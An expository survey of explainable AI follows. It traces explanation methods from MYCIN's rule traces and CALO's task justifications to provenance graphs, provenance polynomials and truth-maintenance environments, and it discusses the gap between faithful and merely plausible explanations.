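# Explaining complex AI systems to people: provenance records, introspection and human understanding

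## What counts as an explanation of an AI system's decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how people can find out why an AI system produced a particular result. The field is nearly as old as AI itself. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that reasoned with hand-written rules, could already show the steps behind its conclusions, as Chari, Gruen and colleagues recount in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020). They define an explanation as an account of a system, its workings, the knowledge behind its reasoning and the specific decision, in a form that suits what the reader understands and needs. Under this definition, an explanation must be both true of the system and useful to the reader, and an account can easily be one without the other.

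*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration lender, built with the UK's data-protection regulator, that recorded every step in its handling of fictitious loan applications. One applicant, a plant operator in Arizona, earned 90,000 a year and wanted to borrow 35,000 over five years to consolidate debts. A machine-learning model estimated a 35.4% chance that the applicant would fail to repay and recommended approval. The lender automatically refused applications with an estimate above 50%, automatically approved those at 20% or less, and sent the rest to a loan officer. The officer refused this application despite the model's recommendation.

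### Three places to look for an answer

One way to explain a decision is to show what went into it. *Provenance* is a record of the data, steps, people and programs that produced a result. *PROV-Overview* (2013), a guide to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for such records, says people can use them to assess whether the result is good, reliable or trustworthy. A *provenance graph* shows the record as a network that links each result to what it came from. In the loan case, a reader can start at the refusal and work back to the officer, the lender's review policy, the model's recommendation, the application form, a credit history and a credit score.

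All of this can be correct and still not answer the applicant's question. The graph shows that the officer used the form, the history, the score and the recommendation, but it gives no reason for going against the recommendation. There is a similar gap earlier in the graph, where the model's own work appears as a single step about six milliseconds long. Huynh and colleagues could record only that certain data went into the model, not whether those data affected its output.

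A record can also be false, since it holds whatever its programmers chose to write into it. This one labels the reviewer a person and the review a human-led activity, although a program simulated the loan officer's decision in the demonstration. Huynh and colleagues disclose this, but a real bank whose officers accepted every recommendation without checking it would produce the same labels. The researchers list as an open question how to tell from a record whether a human's involvement was meaningful.

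A *trace-based explanation* accounts for a result by the steps that led to it. When a program reasons by rules, the trace is the reasoning, and a person can follow it. The trace of a learned model's decision on a loan, for example, shows only that the software computed some features, ran the model and got 0.354.

Learning more requires looking inside the model, which today is often a neural network. A *neural network* consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same afterwards. The *activations*, the numbers that the units compute while the network processes an input, differ from one applicant to the next. To learn how the network handled a particular applicant, someone would therefore have to read the activations for that case.

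In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), whose references stop in 2018, Sheh and Monteath point out that anyone with access can print out all of a network's weights and activations. The printout would be a true account of the decision, but it would be useless for all but the most trivial problems. Models that are considered readable can have the same problem. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of if-then tests, usually on one attribute at a time, so it can learn a boundary as simple as "x equals y" only by breaking it into many small rules, which Sheh and Monteath judge to be as uninformative to a person as a network's weights.

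A *feature attribution* is a common way round this. It scores how much each part of the input, such as the credit score or the size of the loan, influenced the output. Some methods compute the scores from quantities inside the model, while others change the input and observe how the output changes. The scores show which attributes counted, but usually not how the model combined them. In the loan case, even perfect scores would explain only the 0.354, and the model that produced it recommended approval, so the applicant would receive an accurate explanation of the wrong step.

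The remaining option is to ask the decision-maker. The officer could give a reason, and so could a language model if the lender had used one. A *language model* is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. Each word of that text becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can affect the answer, but it is still output, not a record of the activations.

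Many systems now use a language model as an *agent*, meaning that the model acts in steps by calling tools. The model writes a request, perhaps for a credit file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model writes its next step. (The W3C standard uses "agent" for any person, organisation or program responsible for a step, so it covers both the loan officer and the lender's computer.) A language-model agent may leave a log of its tool calls, a set of activations and a written justification, and these may not be consistent with one another.

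A *self-report* is any statement that a system makes about its own state or reasons, such as "I refused because the existing debts were too high", whether the system is a person or a machine. Self-reports are the easiest of these explanations to read, but they can be fluent and reasonable even when they are unconnected with what happened.

### Introspection and rationalisation

Sheh and Monteath classify explanations by where their information comes from. An *introspective explanation* uses information from the process that made the decision, and the information keeps the meaning it had there. A *post-hoc rationalisation* draws on another source, for instance a second program that sees only inputs and outputs and constructs an account to fit them. These two types are the ends of a continuum. An explanation that uses some of a network's internal quantities, without any guarantee that they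 played the same part in the decision, falls somewhere in the middle.

The distinction matters because any number of accounts can fit a given decision, just as any number of curves can pass through a single point, but only one account matches the process at a given level of detail. An account that fits every past decision may still get the next one wrong, and nobody can know where it will fail without testing the system. A reader may also be unable to tell whether an explanation describes the process or only fits the decisions.

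*Introspection*, a system's access to its own internal state, comes in two forms. Programmers can build it in as queries, such as a command that prints the list a program keeps of the rules it has applied. The printed answer describes the system's state because someone wrote code that connects the two. A language model might instead learn in training to report something about its own activations. Since nobody programmed that connection, researchers need experiments to establish whether it exists, and the model's claim to introspect is not enough.

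An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches the process that produced the decision, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. Sheh and Monteath would accept less faithfulness for more plausibility where little is at stake. If a service robot surprises its owner, they would let it give the explanation she is most likely to accept, provided that it fits the behaviour she is likely to see. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want the true reason. The loan decision also calls for the true reason, because an applicant given a plausible but false one would end up contesting a reason the system never used.

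### People who gave the wrong reasons

People, too, can give plausible accounts of their decisions that are not faithful. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which interviewers asked passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the 52 participants preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

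Nisbett and Wilson propose that people in this situation judge which causes would be plausible rather than remember how they chose. Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but their position on a table is not. Psychologists call the result *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that is not based on the real causes.

If that is right, people should be no better at explaining their own judgements than strangers are at guessing the explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on a woman applying for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgement. Other people,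 who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement.

The readers' reports of what influenced their judgments of the applicant's intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects, but the strangers' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' reports of what influenced how much they liked her correlated −0.31 with the real effects, and the strangers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. Such a report would require *privileged access*, which is information that a system has about itself and that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

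The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson state themselves. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The people at the stocking table may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Questions asked seconds or minutes after a choice cannot show that nobody ever has access to the process. Critics later reanalysed the job-application data and found signs that the readers did have some access. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the experiment cannot discredit introspection, because the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas the proper object of introspection is the process itself. That may be right, but someone who asks why the lender refused her is asking for the cause, and the objection does not challenge the finding about causes.

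There is more reason for caution with a language model. It has learned from text in which people explain themselves, so it can produce plausible reasons without access to its own activations. A convincing self-report is therefore weak evidence that the model has described its own workings, and even a correct one may come from general knowledge of what usually causes such decisions. Testing for this requires an experiment that applies Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outside observer to the model.

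### Understanding, and who needs it

Here, a person understands a system to the extent that she can predict what it will do, judge when it is wrong, and correct it. Experimenters can test these abilities, and a feeling that the system makes sense is a poor substitute for them. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 8,860 UK adults in which more information about a credit algorithm's inner workings made people more confident in judging its decisions but, on average, worse at it. A person may also have one of the three abilities without another. For example, a loan officer may learn to predict a credit model's estimate for almost any applicant and still not know which estimates to distrust.

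Different people also need different parts of an explanation. A developer wants to repair the system, so one decision matters to her mainly for what it shows about others. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its makers would want to know which features of the image led to the mistake, and also how the training data produced it, because that may show where the system will make the same mistake again. They find that explanations that reach back into training are largely missing from the research.

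An operator, the person who works with the system's output, has to decide what to do in each case. In an example from Chari and colleagues, a physician who receives an unexpected treatment recommendation wants to know what in the patient's condition led to it and how it fits with known biology. The patient needs more basic information about the illness and what is unusual in his own case, and a hospital administrator may be looking for bias. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) adds auditors and regulators to these audiences.

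A person affected by an AI system's decision can check the facts about herself and contest the outcome, but she usually cannot repair or overrule the system. Huynh and colleagues worked with the regulator's experts to identify thirteen kinds of explanation that their lender might owe someone. Eight answer the applicant's questions, such as where the lender got its data, whether the data are correct and whether a human took part. The other five concern the institution, such as who chose the training data and how often anyone checks the model's accuracy.

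The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on what explanation an applicant is owed. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth EUR 10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The Swiss legal site CDBF reports in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain* that the scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but need not disclose the algorithm. The explanation must therefore be both faithful to the process and useful to the customer. Huynh and colleagues had also required that the people concerned be able to understand their lender's explanations, but their three-month project did not get as far as testing whether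 anyone could.

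## How did rule-based systems and early software assistants explain themselves?

MYCIN advised physicians on treating infections. It used a patient's symptoms and laboratory results to work out which organisms were probably responsible and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its programmers had obtained from experts. Under one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a *certainty factor*, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

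The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it checked the conditions of the rules that could conclude something about identity. A condition it could not yet settle became a new goal, which it pursued by trying further rules or by asking the physician. While it worked, it built a *history tree* that placed each new goal below the rule that had made it necessary. The tree also recorded which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

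MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. The researchers realised that a physician could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added the history tree and a second command, HOW.

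### Asking WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program finds the next goal up in its tree of goals and prints the rule that connects the two. The explanation is that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, which is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program moves up another level and prints the rule that uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

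The HOW command moves down the reasoning tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program names the rule responsible and its certainty factor. When she then asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered.

MYCIN's programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so a single routine could translate any rule and nobody had to write an explanation for each one. The physician therefore read the rule that the program had actually used, which makes this kind of explanation highly faithful. However, the explanation routines could not read the code of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that selected and applied the rules. The programmers had built their own knowledge of the interpreter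 into the routines, so changing either one alone could have produced false explanations.

Because the tree recorded failures, physicians could also ask about what MYCIN had not done. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey gives an example in which the user asks whether the program considered that the patient might be taking steroids. MYCIN replies that one rule could have used this information, but that the patient was already known not to be taking them. Further questions reveal that MYCIN had never asked about steroids. It had inferred with complete certainty that the patient had received none, because the user had said that the patient's defences against infection were not weakened. A physician who knew that the patient had received steroids could have found the mistake and the rule that caused it.

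### The missing reasons

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He was surprised at how little the explanations helped students. For example, one rule prevents the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. A trace can show that MYCIN rejected the drug because the patient was 5, but not why the rule exists. Tetracycline builds up in developing bones and discolours a child's permanent teeth, but nobody had put this into the rule base. Without that reason, a reader can predict what the program will do with the next child but cannot judge whether an exception would be sensible.

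The experts had left the reasons out unintentionally. Clancey reports that physicians very often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or justified them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. He thinks experts can skip the intermediate steps because these are generally the same for every patient.

It is also unclear how much of the reason an explanation should give. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go down to chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches a concept they already know, such as an undesirable change to the body. A satisfying explanation may still be false. Teachers used to tell medical students to think of bacteria as eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited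 the explanation, but it still helps students remember the sign.

MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons for their order. One rule checks whether the infection is meningitis before checking whether the meningitis is bacterial. Its author was moving from the general to the specific, but the program contained only the resulting order. Another rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition only spares the user a pointless question about a child's drinking, but in the printed rule it looks like medical evidence. In other cases the order had no reason behind it, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them.

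*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of the field, distinguishes these gaps using the example of a program that attributes a car's breakdown to a clogged fuel filter. A trace gives the symptom and the rule that links it to the filter. A *strategic explanation* adds that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. A *deep explanation* adds that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

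### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

To address the problem of strategy, Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, reorganised MYCIN's medical knowledge and put the method of diagnosis into separate *meta-rules*, which choose between lines of reasoning and do not mention particular diseases. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example of the explanations this made possible. When prompted to enter whether a patient called Mary has recently been in hospital, the user types WHY. NEOMYCIN prints that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history, and that there are general questions it has not yet asked, where MYCIN would have printed a rule about a bacterium. NEOMYCIN could also print its strategy as a general principle that a student could apply to other patients.

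Such a strategy still does not explain the tetracycline rule. William Swartout approached that problem by looking at how people write such programs. Whoever writes a rule has a reason for including it, but that reason is unlikely to appear in the finished rule base. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) therefore had a program write the advice program and record how it did so.

XPLAIN started from a *domain model*, which contained facts and causal relationships, and a set of *domain principles*, which were methods for achieving goals. Southwick explains that each principle included the goal it could achieve, the facts that had to hold for it to apply, and the method itself. An automatic programmer used the principles to break an abstract goal into more and more specific ones until it reached steps that a computer could execute. If someone had used this approach for the tetracycline rule, the model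 might have contained the fact that the drug discolours developing teeth, and a principle might have required a check for harmful side effects before any prescription. The automatic programmer would have combined the two into a test of the patient's age. To justify the test, XPLAIN would have followed its record back to the fact and the principle.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted the dose of the drug digitalis for heart patients. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major portions of it and judged the new explanations superior. However, someone first had to write down the causal knowledge, and the explanations could be no more accurate than that knowledge. If the domain model had contained the claim that bacteria eat glucose, XPLAIN could have given it as a justification that was faithful to the program but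 medically wrong.

### Explaining an assistant that acts

MYCIN and its successors explained their conclusions. Users of a software assistant may also want to know why it is doing something, why it has not finished and what it will do next. CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was an office assistant funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and had components from 22 organisations. ICEE, the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment, explained CALO's actions.

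*Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, by McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, uses the example of an assistant that has to buy a laptop for its user. The assistant works through three subtasks. GetQuotes obtains quotes from three sources, GetApproval gets a representative of the approving organisation to sign a form, and SendOrderToPurchasing sends a requisition form. Suppose the quotes have arrived and the user asks why the assistant is doing GetApproval.

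ICEE first identifies the type of question and passes it to the component that explains tasks. This component needs information from SPARK, CALO's task manager. SPARK has a *belief-desire-intention* design, so it stores facts about its situation, along with its goals and the procedures it has started to reach them. Other programs can retrieve this information through *introspective predicates*, which are built-in queries about SPARK's own state.

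There are three kinds of predicate. Procedure predicates return information that does not depend on a particular run, such as the steps of the laptop procedure and whether a person wrote it or CALO learned it. Execution predicates return information about the current run and its history, such as whether GetQuotes has finished and when GetApproval began. Projection predicates return what SPARK is due to do next and the alternatives that were available in its past decisions.

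A program called a *wrapper* uses these predicates to take a snapshot of SPARK. It queries SPARK for the current intentions, the procedure that led to each one and the conditions that held before that procedure could start, repeating such queries until it has the whole structure behind the current task. It then saves the snapshot in a task database, whose format does not depend on SPARK. To explain an assistant with a different task manager, programmers would have to write a new wrapper but could keep the rest of ICEE.

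ICEE uses the database to build a *justification*, which has the form of a proof. Its conclusion is always that the assistant is currently carrying out the task in question, and three arguments support it:

- *Relevance*: the task furthers a goal that the user already knows about and accepts. GetApproval is part of buying the laptop.
- *Applicability*: the conditions for starting the task held when it started. The three quotes had arrived.
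- *Termination*: a condition for ending the task has not yet been met. Nobody has signed the form.

McGuinness and colleagues note that earlier explanation systems generally did not deal with termination or distinguish relevance from applicability. Both matter less for a program that only draws conclusions, but a user whose laptop has not arrived may care most about the missing signature.

The full proof contains more than most users would want to read, so ICEE uses an *explanation strategy* to select and present part of it. The simplest strategy shows the hierarchy of tasks, for example that GetApproval is a subgoal of buying a laptop. Other strategies present the conditions for starting or ending the task, or the source of the procedure. Only some of these true answers would help a particular user, so ICEE chooses based on the question, the state of the system, past interactions and a model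 of the user, which at the time contained only the user's preferences. It also suggests follow-up questions, such as why the subtask is not yet complete, so that a user who gets an unhelpful answer can ask for another.

Like MYCIN, ICEE could not supply reasons that nobody had recorded. For example, if a company requires a signature because of past fraud, the procedure may include the signature requirement without mentioning the fraud. Procedures that CALO had learned were even harder to explain, because no human author had chosen their steps. McGuinness and colleagues planned further work on explaining learned procedures, and *Explanation of adaptive systems* (Glass, 2011) presents ICEE as a single framework for explaining machine learning, deduction and tasks.

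### Joining reasons to sources

The user might also ask what sources the assistant relied on. MYCIN could give limited answers to this question. It could show a physician that a fact came from her own earlier answer, and a consultation that Hasling and colleagues reproduce shows the name of a rule's author under the rule. CALO needed a more general method because its conclusions came from many components that reasoned in different ways.

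ICEE used the Proof Markup Language (PML), a shared format for programs to record how they reached a result. PML, which predates the W3C's PROV standard by several years, was the core of Inference Web, a set of tools for storing, browsing and summarising explanations. Its basic unit is the *node set*, a conclusion together with one or more inference steps that could justify it. Each step identifies the inference rule and the earlier conclusions it used, each with its own node set. PML also has terms for sources and authors, and a separate vocabulary for trust.

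Suppose the assistant concludes that one of the three suppliers is the cheapest. In PML, the record would link this conclusion to a comparison of three prices, and each price to the step that extracted it and the quote it came from. A user who followed these links might discover that the comparison was correct but that one of the quotes was a year old. The user could not have discovered this from a trace of the reasoning alone, or learned from a list of the documents how the assistant used them.

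### What CALO's users wanted

To find out what would make people trust such an assistant, the researchers interviewed ten people who had used CALO for various tasks over about two weeks. They ranged from an active CALO developer to someone with no prior knowledge of the project. In an updated version of the paper, McGuinness and colleagues add that all ten were from SRI International, the research institute where two of the paper's authors worked, and that they knew in advance that the interviews would be about trust and understanding. The interviewers followed a script of open-ended and ranking questions.

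Most of the users were wary of CALO because they could not see how it worked. When the reasoning behind an action was not apparent, they mistrusted the result, and they wanted to check even results that looked reasonable. They said that explaining the system's behaviour was a key way to establish trust. Many also said they could not tell whether to trust a result because they did not know where the information came from. They said they would need little or no further verification if CALO explained its sources.

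*Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) identified eight major themes that affected users' trust in CALO and concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns users had raised. MYCIN's developers had earlier surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable medical advice program.

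The interviews and the survey recorded what people said they wanted, but didn't test whether explanations improved anyone's decisions. The CALO researchers wanted to learn which factors users *believed* influenced their trust, and people can be very wrong about what influences them, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. Users also wanted to do less checking, which could even have made their decisions worse, because a result with a reputable source can still be wrong. The interviews are reasonable evidence about which questions an assistant should be able to answer, and McGuinness and colleagues used them to decide which explanation strategies to build first.

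### Reasons that a program could look up

MYCIN, NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and ICEE could all give faithful explanations because their programmers had stored the goals, rules and conditions that controlled the system as separate, labelled items that a second program could look up. Raja and Goel argue in *Introspective Self-Explanation in Analytical Agents* that, to explain itself through introspection, a system must be designed with an explicit representation of its tasks, the methods it uses for them and the knowledge those methods use and create.

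A neural network that has learned to make the same decisions need not contain anything of this kind. A program can read every weight and activation, but none of these numbers is labeled as a goal or as a condition that was met before the network acted. If a neural network had decided to seek approval for the laptop, ICEE's wrapper could still have recorded that the form went out and that the quotes had arrived first. But it could not have looked up which procedure had led to this intention, because the network would not have stored that information. Some researchers have since tested whether a language model can learn to report such things about itself.

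## How does a provenance record show what a decision depended on?

A provenance record can cover a neural network as well as a rule-based program, because it only has to contain what each step received and produced. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) shows how an analyst can use such a record. In its fictional exercise, several programs conclude that a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, was at one point in the USA. They reach this conclusion by three routes, starting from position signals sent by the ship's transponder, a report by an invented outlet called Shipping News International, and a Twitter post. The analyst may want to know whether the conclusion would still have support if one of these sources turned out to be worthless.

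### What a record contains

The programs in the exercise recorded their work in PROV, the W3C standard. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its three basic types. An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as the news report. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as when a program searches the report for names. The program and the news outlet are both *agents*, which the standard defines broadly.

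The main relations connect these types. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. One entity *was derived from* another, and an entity *was attributed to* an agent. The relation names are in the past tense because the record describes what has already happened. The analyst can follow these relations back from the conclusion about the ship to the inference that generated it, then to the names "Lady Ada" and "USA" that the inference used, and then to the news report and its outlet.

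An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The standard does not specify when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to decide. In the loan case, any of the four items that the officer used may have had no effect on the decision.

### Adding and multiplying inputs

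A list of everything that went into a conclusion does not show which inputs had to be used together and which were alternatives. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) presents a way to record the difference with ordinary algebra. The method gives each input to a database query a letter. If a result needs several inputs together, the method multiplies their letters, and if there are several ways to derive the result, it adds the terms. An absent input has the value 0.

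Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, gives a small example. Sue's notes say that cats eat mice (*p*) and rats (*q*). Val's notes say that some mice are grey (*r*), some mice are red (*s*) and rats are grey (*t*). A program combines the two sets of notes to work out the colours of cats' food:

- Grey: *pr* + *qt*
- Red: *ps*

Suppose Val was wrong about mice. Setting *r* and *s* to 0 turns the second expression into 0, so the program has no grounds left for the claim that cats eat red food. The first expression becomes *qt*, so the evidence about rats still supports the claim about grey food.

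These expressions are *provenance polynomials*. They follow the laws of a *commutative semiring*, which are roughly the rules of school algebra without subtraction. Green and colleagues prove that the standard rules for rearranging a query hold for labelled data exactly when the labels obey these laws. Databases rearrange queries to run them faster, and the recorded provenance should not change when they do.

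Green and colleagues call the set of all contributing inputs *why-provenance*, and suggest *how-provenance* as a name for their polynomials. In one of their examples, two results have the same why-provenance, the inputs *r* and *s*. Their polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. The first means that there are three derivations, two of which use *r* twice and one of which uses *r* and *s* together. If *r* proves unreliable, the first result loses all its support, but the second keeps two derivations that use only *s*. Nobody could have predicted this from the why-provenance. (The terms vary. Tannen calls the plain set of inputs *lineage*, and uses "why-provenance" for a set of sets that keeps the alternatives apart.)

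The algebra is much better at explaining why a result is present than why one is missing. Tannen said in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information, such as the reason for a missing result. MYCIN's history tree could sometimes supply that reason.

### Removing evidence about the *Lady Ada*

Friedman and colleagues do not use polynomials, but their example is easy to write as one. Let *T* be the transponder data and *G* the geographic inference that turns them into a location. Let *N* be the news report and *P* the Twitter post. Both texts go through *named-entity recognition* (*E*), which finds the names of things such as ships and countries, and then through an inference that matches patterns among those names (*M*). The support for the conclusion is:

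*TG* + *NEM* + *PEM*

An analyst might distrust the transponder because the ship reports its own position. Removing all self-reported data sets *T* to 0 and leaves *NEM* + *PEM*, so the conclusion still has support. If the analyst also removes named-entity recognition, *E* becomes 0 and so does the whole expression. The record then contains no reason to believe the ship was in the USA, though it may have been.

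The polynomial also shows how independent the routes are. The last two terms factor into *EM*(*N* + *P*), which shows that the news report and the post passed through the same software. A fault in that software could make both appear to support a false conclusion. An analyst who saw only a list of three sources would probably think the conclusion better supported than it is.

No letter appears in all three terms, so no single source or step is necessary. To defeat the conclusion, the analyst has to remove *T* or *G*, and also remove either both texts or one of the shared steps.

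### Computing the answer with environments

Friedman and colleagues perform these removals with a method from *truth-maintenance systems*, programs that record the reasons for another program's conclusions. In De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986), a problem solver draws the inferences and the truth-maintenance system records them. For each item, the system stores one or more *environments*, which are sets of things that together are enough to support the item. The conclusion about the ship has three environments, {*T*, *G*}, {*N*, *E*, *M*} and {*P*, *E*, *M*}, one for each term of the polynomial.

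The computation starts at the sources, each of which has a single environment containing only that source. When a step needs two inputs, the system joins each environment of one input to each environment of the other and adds the step. An item with several derivations collects the environments from all of them. If one environment contains all of another, the larger one is redundant. Tannen shows the same simplification in algebra, where 2*x*²*y* + *xy* + 5*y*² + *xz* reduces to *y* + *xz*. The term *xy* drops out because *y* is enough by itself.

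To *refute* a source or a step, the software crosses out every environment that contains it. An item with no environments left loses its support, and so may whatever depends on it. Because the environments already exist, an analyst can switch evidence off and on in a web browser without running the analysis again. The software also indexes them by agent, source, class of source and class of operation, so the analyst can, for example, remove all self-reported data at once. However, if a step needs ten inputs and each has three environments, the software may have to store 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

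With the record and its environments, the analyst can answer several kinds of question:

- *Foundations*: what does the conclusion rest on? Tracing back from it leads to the transponder, the news report and the post.
- *Alternatives*: in what other ways could the programs have reached it? Each environment is a separate way.
- *Necessity*: could the conclusion do without a given item? It could not if the item were in every environment.
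- *Sensitivity*: what changes if some of the evidence goes? Refuting it gives the answer.
- *Impact*: what else would a faulty item affect? Tracing forward from named-entity recognition leads to everything that used the names it found.

The answers about necessity and sensitivity are counterfactual in a limited sense. They show whether the rest of the record would still support the conclusion, but not what the programs would have done if the evidence had been missing. If the transponder had been switched off, for example, a program might have looked for satellite images instead.

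### Weighing the evidence

Most evidence is only partly reliable, so Friedman and colleagues added the DIVE (Dynamic Information Validation and Explanation) ontology, a vocabulary for recording judgements about it. An *appraisal* records how much confidence a person or program has in an entity, activity or agent. *Evidence* links one entity to another that it supports or undermines. A *preference* ranks one item above another, all else being equal, and a *nexus* marks a set of entities as fitting together or conflicting. If agents appraise the same item differently, the record keeps each appraisal.

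The software can then carry confidence forward from the sources to the conclusion. In the demonstration, a person gives the Shipping News International document a confidence of 0.1. The outlet starts with a relatively high score, but the document's low score dominates the rest of that route. The conclusion has three derivations, one with high confidence, one with moderate confidence and one with low confidence.

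The user chooses whether to combine scores by taking their minimum, maximum or average. Suppose the transponder data score 0.9, the post 0.6 and the news report 0.1, and every piece of software scores 0.95. Within a route, the minimum is a sensible choice, since the inputs and steps are all needed. The maximum would give every route 0.95, so that good software would make up for a worthless document. Taking the minimum within each route gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the confidence in the conclusion then depends on how the routes are combined:

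| Rule for combining routes | All three routes | Without the news report | Without the transponder data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The same evidence can therefore justify a confidence of 0.1 or 0.9. The minimum seems a poor rule here, because a single bad document can cancel out good evidence that does not depend on it. Averaging has a similar fault, and its result also depends on how the programmer arranged the graph. If the software averaged the two text routes first and then averaged the result with the transponder route, the confidence would be 0.625 instead of 0.53. The maximum avoids both problems but does not increase when sources agree.

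Friedman and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian method, which treats the scores as probabilities, could make a conclusion with several derivations more credible than any one of its sources. If the three routes were independent, the probability that at least one was sound would be 1 − (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.96. But the two text routes share their software, so this figure would be too high. Whichever rule the analyst chooses, the result also depends on the original scores, which are someone's judgements.

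### Following a decision across organisations

All the programs in the *Lady Ada* exercise wrote to one shared database. In practice, the data behind a decision often pass through several organisations, and people usually lose track of the data at each handover. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording the whole *decision pipeline*, which includes the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects.

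They describe a chain in which sensor readings go into a predictive model, whose output goes into a database. Another program queries the database and passes the result, with other data, to a second model that triggers an action. In a smart home, the chain might begin with a weather forecast or a wearable device that infers the resident's mood, and end with a change to the heating. A different company could be responsible for each part. A faulty sensor could cause trouble far away and much later, and an explanation of the final model alone would not reveal the cause.

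With a record of the full chain, an investigator could find out whether the sensor gave invalid readings, a designer chose poor data or someone used a model for the wrong purpose. The investigator could also identify the organisation responsible, or show that a company had acted properly. Singh and colleagues point out that the law often requires information about who is involved, what is happening to the data and what the risks are, rather than details of how an algorithm works.

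A system could also use provenance before it acts. For example, it could reject expired data or data that came through an unreliable organisation. Developers could check where their training data came from, which might help them spot errors or bias before building a model.

Singh and colleagues present this as a proposal with open research questions, and they have not tested it. It would depend on companies sharing their records. If one company in the smart home's chain refused, the investigator could not trace the fault past that company.

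### Following a calculation inside a model

Most provenance records treat a model as one step, as the loan record did. *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI* (Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich, 2024) describes a tool, PXAI, that records the steps inside the model as a graph while it runs. The points in the graph are either values, such as inputs, weights, intermediate results and outputs, or operations, such as a sum or a multiplication. Tracing backward from an output shows every value that went into it, and tracing forward from an input shows everything it reached.

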